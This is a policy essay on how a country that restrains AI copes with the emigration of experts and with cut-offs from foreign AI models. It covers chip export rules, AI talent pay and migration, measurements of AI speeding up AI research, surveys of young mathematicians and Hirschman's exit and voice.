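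Falling behind matters more for some uses than for others. A stored model can still do everything it could do when it was downloaded. If it was good enough to check prescriptions in December, it will be good enough in June, except for new drugs it hasn't learned about. Researchers who compete with foreign laboratories are in a harder position. If AI resembles the science of 1914, when losing access to the very best work did the most harm, a year-old model could leave them far behind.

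### Chips and people to run it

The best open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. Just loading it would fill about 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Serving a whole country takes far more, and Moonshot, the model's developer, ran short of capacity to serve it.

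A country could rent foreign chips to run its copy, but it would then depend on a supplier again. In November 2026 the US government extended its chip restrictions to remote use, so that buyers can't avoid them by renting chips in a third country (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule restricts chip sales to data centers in countries under arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Most countries that might restrain AI are probably not on those lists today, but renting chips abroad doesn't protect a country from the government that controls the chips' export.

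A society that caps compute would therefore have to exempt some chips at home if it wanted this fallback. Some useful models need very little hardware. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. At the other extreme, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers, but few small countries have the machines and researchers to do that.

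The country also needs the engineers and specialists who might have emigrated to install the model, connect it to local records and notice when its answers are wrong. It needs them before a cut-off as well, because an untested system may fail when people first depend on it. If AI stops altogether, the country needs people who have kept in practice at doing the work without it.

But keeping good experts doesn't remove the risk. After 1914, scientists of above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. They had more papers to lose, but they had also made better use of foreign research. A country's best scientists may get the most out of foreign AI and so be hurt most by its withdrawal, even though they are also best able to carry on alone.

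### Losing people and losing access

Most experts stay in their country, and those who emigrate do so through thousands of separate decisions, usually over years, whereas an AI model can be withdrawn from a whole country in a day with a single letter.

| | Emigration of experts | Cut-off from foreign AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each expert | A company or a government |
| Usual speed | Years | Hours or days |
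| Extent | Usually a minority of experts | Possibly every user in the country |
| Reversal | Slow, since few may return and training takes years | Possibly within weeks, if the supplier agrees |

A rough calculation shows when each loss is worse. Suppose foreign AI does a share *a* of a country's expert work and people do the rest. Over ten years, a fifth of the experts leave at a steady rate and nobody replaces them. In those ten years the country loses 1.1 × (1 − *a*) times its normal annual output. A total cut-off costs the same if it lasts for

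$$T = \frac{1.1\,(1-a)}{a}$$

years.

| Share of expert work that foreign AI does | Cut-off that costs as much as ten years of emigration |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 years |
| 60% | 9 months |
| 90% | 6 weeks |

When AI does little of the work, a country should worry mainly about emigration, because a cut-off would have to last ten years to do as much harm as a decade of departures, and few would last that long. When AI does nearly all the work, a cut-off of a month and a half does that much harm. The documented cut-offs from AI lasted three or four weeks and affected one company's products, so they would have done less harm than emigration even in a country where AI did nearly all the work.

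The calculation covers only ten years, but emigration can do damage for much longer, as it did in Germany after 1933. It also assumes that AI doesn't take over the emigrants' work. If AI did, their departure would do less harm, but the country would depend even more on the supplier. Finally, the calculation gives all lost work equal weight, even though hospitals can't postpone emergencies the way a research group can postpone an experiment for three weeks.

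Recovery can lag behind the return of access. After a three-week cut-off, people go back to what they were doing, but after several years, some will have changed careers and students will have chosen other subjects. The isolated scientists of the 1920s could read foreign journals again long before their output recovered.

The two losses can also make each other worse. A country whose engineers have left has fewer people to set up a stored model, so a cut-off hurts it more. And if researchers at home can't use the best AI, some will move to countries where they can use it. But emigrating might not restore their access. Under the June order, a Danish engineer who had moved to San Francisco to work for Anthropic would have lost access to Fable 5, just like one who had stayed in Copenhagen.

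## Labor-market and survey evidence: which people are still worth competing for

In 2026, AI companies were automating more of their own research while paying some researchers more than ever. Both facts help show which people are still scarce, but pay is hard to interpret because a company may want a researcher's skills or just want to keep the researcher from a rival.

### What AI companies pay, and for whom

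When Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, staff there cost about $345,000 each. Top pay in the field reached $500,000 by 2017, and top software engineers earned more than $700,000 around 2023, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. TechSpot cites a Financial Times estimate that senior AI researchers could expect $3 million to $7 million a year by 2025. Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions*. These figures cover different groups of staff, so they show only roughly how fast pay rose.

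The largest known offer, made by Meta to the researcher Andrew Tulloch, could have been worth $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price. According to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, Tulloch turned it down, joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms, and announced his departure in September 2026.

Less famous employees are expensive too. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is about $1.3 million a year for each of roughly 5,300 people.

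The most sought-after group is tiny. A headhunter cited in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thinks only about 200 people in China can lead a large project in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Elite AI specialists there earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

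High pay has not made these people stay. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's researchers had a median tenure of only 0.8 years in the same data, which reflects rapid hiring rather than departures. The research staff had grown by about 150 percent, so at least 60 percent of them were new, and the median would have been under a year even if nobody had left.

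Much of this movement also stays within one country. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI team over the past year, and ChinaTechNews reports that about 30 of them went to Tencent, another Chinese company.

### How governments compete for researchers

Researchers change countries less readily than they change employers. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* covers researchers who wrote the best papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share working in the United States fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent. Emigration from America probably explains little of this shift. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did. China seems to have gained mainly by training and employing more of its own people.

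Governments have tried to influence these flows. In September 2025 the United States put a $100,000 charge on many new applications for the H-1B, its main visa for skilled foreign workers. A few weeks later, China opened a visa for young science and technology graduates who don't yet have a job there. The European Union set aside 500 million euros over three years to attract researchers, which is well under half of what Meta reportedly offered Tulloch. A restraining society is unlikely to outbid AI companies for the people they want most.

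China also tries to stop people from leaving. On September 15, 2026, it introduced exit bans for citizens it considers a threat to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced travel limits since early in the year. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the spouses and children of some executives now need permission even for short trips abroad. Officials had become more worried after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal China later forced it to undo.

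China's controls apply to a small number of founders, executives and top engineers, so the government seems to fear losing what they know more than losing skilled labor in general. The policy could backfire, because ambitious specialists may now leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop. A country that has given up a technology has fewer secrets about it to protect, and so less reason to adopt similar controls.

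### Signs that AI is taking over research labor

The best evidence from inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

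Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Companies pay the most to hire the researchers who do those parts.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent. A company whose researchers get faster has a good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and those chips also speed up progress. Tadepalli uses the formula

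$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

where the labor can be human or AI. If AI doubles the labor and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46 percent. If the company doubles its compute as well, progress doubles. Once Tadepalli counts the added compute, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much departures would slow progress. If people do all the research, losing a fifth of them slows progress by about 12 percent. If AI does half of the labor, losing a fifth of the people slows it by only about 6 percent. Losing a fifth of the compute slows it by about 10 percent in either case, so by this estimate losing compute becomes more serious than losing the same share of people before AI does half of the labor.

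Smaller studies also suggest that each researcher can now do more. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to speed up a training program using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older model, Opus 4.6. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The calculation starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

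The part of the work that humans still do may shrink quickly. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more alarmed. He writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year away from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

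### Young mathematicians

In mathematics, AI has already taken on much of the work that people trained for years to do. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 people between September 17 and October 8, 2026, for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Only 9 percent thought it had risen, according to *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), which also reports that 76 percent expected a harder search for a permanent academic job and 77 percent felt less motivated to do research.

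The sample was not random, because Brandenberger and colleagues asked friends at other universities to pass the survey on. They call it an informal temperature check. Worried students may have been more willing to answer, and the survey counts someone whose chance of staying fell from 90 to 85 percent the same as someone about to quit. Among stem-cell researchers, many more expected to move than actually moved abroad. But almost all the mathematicians answered before October 6, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so the mood may have worsened since.

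A country could lose its next generation of mathematicians without any emigration. Nobody is luring these students abroad, and if they give up on mathematics, they will do so in every country at about the same time. One respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between spending 2,000 on AI tokens and 40,000 a year on a postdoc. Stopping a country's best students from emigrating would not change that choice.

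Access to AI could still influence where mathematicians work. Of the respondents with AI subscriptions, 62 percent paid for them themselves, and one feared a job market divided between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't. Someone with that fear would avoid a country where the best models are unavailable. But Romero reports that 55 percent disliked using AI for research and only 31 percent liked it. One respondent might rather leave the field than do the "maximum AI" version of mathematics. A country that kept AI out of some research could offer such people work they enjoy, and might attract a few from abroad.

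Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, sometimes with no human help. They don't think this makes mathematicians obsolete. They want the profession to care less about who proved something first and more about understanding, judgment and checking what AI produces. They would also hire people on the strength of talks and discussions as well as papers. If they are right, some mathematicians will remain worth competing for, but not necessarily those who used to prove the most theorems.

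### Why pay can rise for a few while demand falls for most

A person who directs research becomes more valuable as she directs more machines. Suppose her decisions make a company's research compute 2 percent more productive. If the company spends $1 billion a year on that compute, she is worth about $20 million a year to it. If it spends $10 billion, she is worth about $200 million, although her work has not changed. An engineer who carries out the experiments gains much less from the bigger budget. Once AI can do the engineer's job for $50,000 a year, the company has little reason to pay the engineer more.

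Mistakes also become more expensive. 宁明亮Seerning estimates that a failed training run on tens of thousands of chips can waste tens of millions of yuan in a few days, sometimes more than 100 million. A company can therefore save money by paying several million yuan to someone who prevents one failure. Even 20 million yuan is less than 0.05 percent of Tencent's capital spending in a single quarter.

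The same commentary argues that companies also bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person. The extra pay then depends on where the current bottleneck is, and can disappear when the bottleneck moves, even if the person's ability hasn't changed. If two companies each offer $10 million mainly to keep a researcher away from the other, their offers are a poor measure of what she would add to a country that isn't in the race, and a restraining society that loses her may lose much less than her salary suggests.

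High pay today also doesn't show that people will stay scarce after full automation. In Restrepo's growth model, the premium for people who can do what AI can't ends suddenly, when AI can do the last of their tasks. Their pay could keep rising until just before that point. It could also fall much earlier, without AI having replaced anyone, if AI companies ran short of money. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centers and chips in 2026, and 宁明亮Seerning expects pay to adjust if that spending slows.

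### What leaves with a person

When an expert emigrates, her country loses more than her labor. Growth models count the labor, which is probably the part AI will replace first.

An AI researcher may also know a company's secret "recipe", the field's word for the many choices behind a successful model, such as its size, its mix of training data and tricks learned from failed experiments. Rivals hire people largely to get these recipes, and 华尔街见闻 reports that some candidates give them away in job interviews. The same report credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with helping ByteDance catch up quickly in AI that handles images and video, though nobody knows what ByteDance would have achieved without him.

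When an employee leaves, the company loses their labor but still knows the secrets they take with them. Alibaba still knew what Zhou knew, and lost only the advantage of being the one company that knew it. In AI that advantage may not last long, since the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. A restraining society worries instead that its former specialists will help others build the technology it wanted to hold back. A good recipe is more useful to a company with a lot of compute, so until AI can find such recipes itself, one emigrant could do more to advance the technology abroad than she ever did at home.

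The ability to direct and check AI will probably stay valuable longer than ordinary research labor. Health workers in the Nigerian trial often could not tell good advice from bad, and a country that rents AI needs some people who can. It may need far fewer of them than it needed researchers, but it can't easily identify them in advance. It must also train successors, or it will run out of supervisors when the current ones retire.

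### Whether owners take their capital with them

When business owners emigrate, their companies' capital often stays behind. According to TaxProf Blog, Google co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada in late 2025, just before the date that determined who would owe a proposed one-time tax on California's billionaires. California stood to lose tax revenue, but Google's offices and data centers did not move with him.

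Rich Chinese have moved money abroad while staying in China themselves, and may hold as much as $1.2 trillion in offshore trusts and similar arrangements. In late July 2026 the government put a 20 percent tax on offshore trusts, along with a charge on people who leave the country. A lawyer in Singapore told reporters that clients had no way to restructure around the new tax. A large state can therefore tax some wealth that has already left the country, though this would be harder for a small one.

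An owner's move matters more when she also runs the business. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues found in *Taxing Top Wealth* (2024) that companies in Scandinavia shrank after their owners emigrated, but so few owners left that the whole economy hardly suffered. In AI, a start-up is the most likely to leave with its founder, since it may consist of twenty people and some rented compute, while a company with its own data centers would leave much more behind. A technologically restrained society should therefore watch where owners make their next investment at least as closely as where they live.

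### Exit and voice

The best-known account of how departures affect the place people leave is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) by the economist Albert Hirschman. He argued that people who are unhappy with a company, a school or a government can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Exit is a sign to the people in charge that something is wrong, but it can also remove the people most able to fix it. If the parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their most demanding critics and may get worse. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

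On this account, a society that restrains technology should treat the departure of its scientists as a warning. Scientists understand the harm a restriction does better than most people, and the government hears less about that harm once they leave. A harmful ban might then last for decades because nobody left has the knowledge to challenge it. The finding that emigration can weaken political accountability in poorer countries supports this fear.

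But people may also leave because they disagree with their neighbors about what makes a good society. TaxProf Blog describes the Tiebout hypothesis, which holds that households sort themselves among places according to the mix of taxes and public services they prefer. People could sort themselves by technology policy in the same way. Those who want to build AI would move to places that allow it, and those who prefer to live with less of it would stay or arrive from abroad. The restrained society would lose some skilled people, but it would have less conflict over its rules, and its restraint would be more likely to survive the next election.

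A rise in support for restraint doesn't show whether people changed their minds or opponents left. Suppose 60 of a country's 100 leading experts support a ban and 40 oppose it. If half of the opponents and a tenth of the supporters emigrate, 54 supporters and 20 opponents remain. Support has risen from 60 to 73 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. The government would learn more by asking the same people again some years later, wherever they live by then. If doctors and teachers whom the ban doesn't affect are also leaving, the country probably has a wider problem. If people who want restraint are arriving, a better explanation is that people are moving to places whose policies they prefer. Staying doesn't prove that someone agrees with the ban, because many people have parents to care for or can't afford to move.

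Hirschman concluded from the fall of East Germany that exit can strengthen voice, revising his earlier view that it weakens it. For years, emigration to the West had removed people who might have opposed the government. But in 1989, seeing thousands leave through Hungary helped bring others onto the streets, including some who chanted that they were staying. If many researchers left a restraining society at once, those who remained might similarly demand a change in policy.

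The very rich can keep their political influence at home after they leave. After moving to Nevada, Brin gave another $20 million to a group that opposed the California tax, bringing his total to more than $100 million. An ordinary scientist who emigrates has no comparable influence. People also leave AI companies because they want more restraint. 凤凰网 reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 over fears that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might be unable to control.

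AI could also change who has a voice among those who stay. Hirschman thought that governments and managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, if losing them would hurt. A government that can replace its engineers with rented AI has little reason to worry about them emigrating, and may pay less attention to their objections to its policies. The owners of compute and the suppliers of foreign models could still do serious damage by leaving, so the government would have more reason to listen to them.
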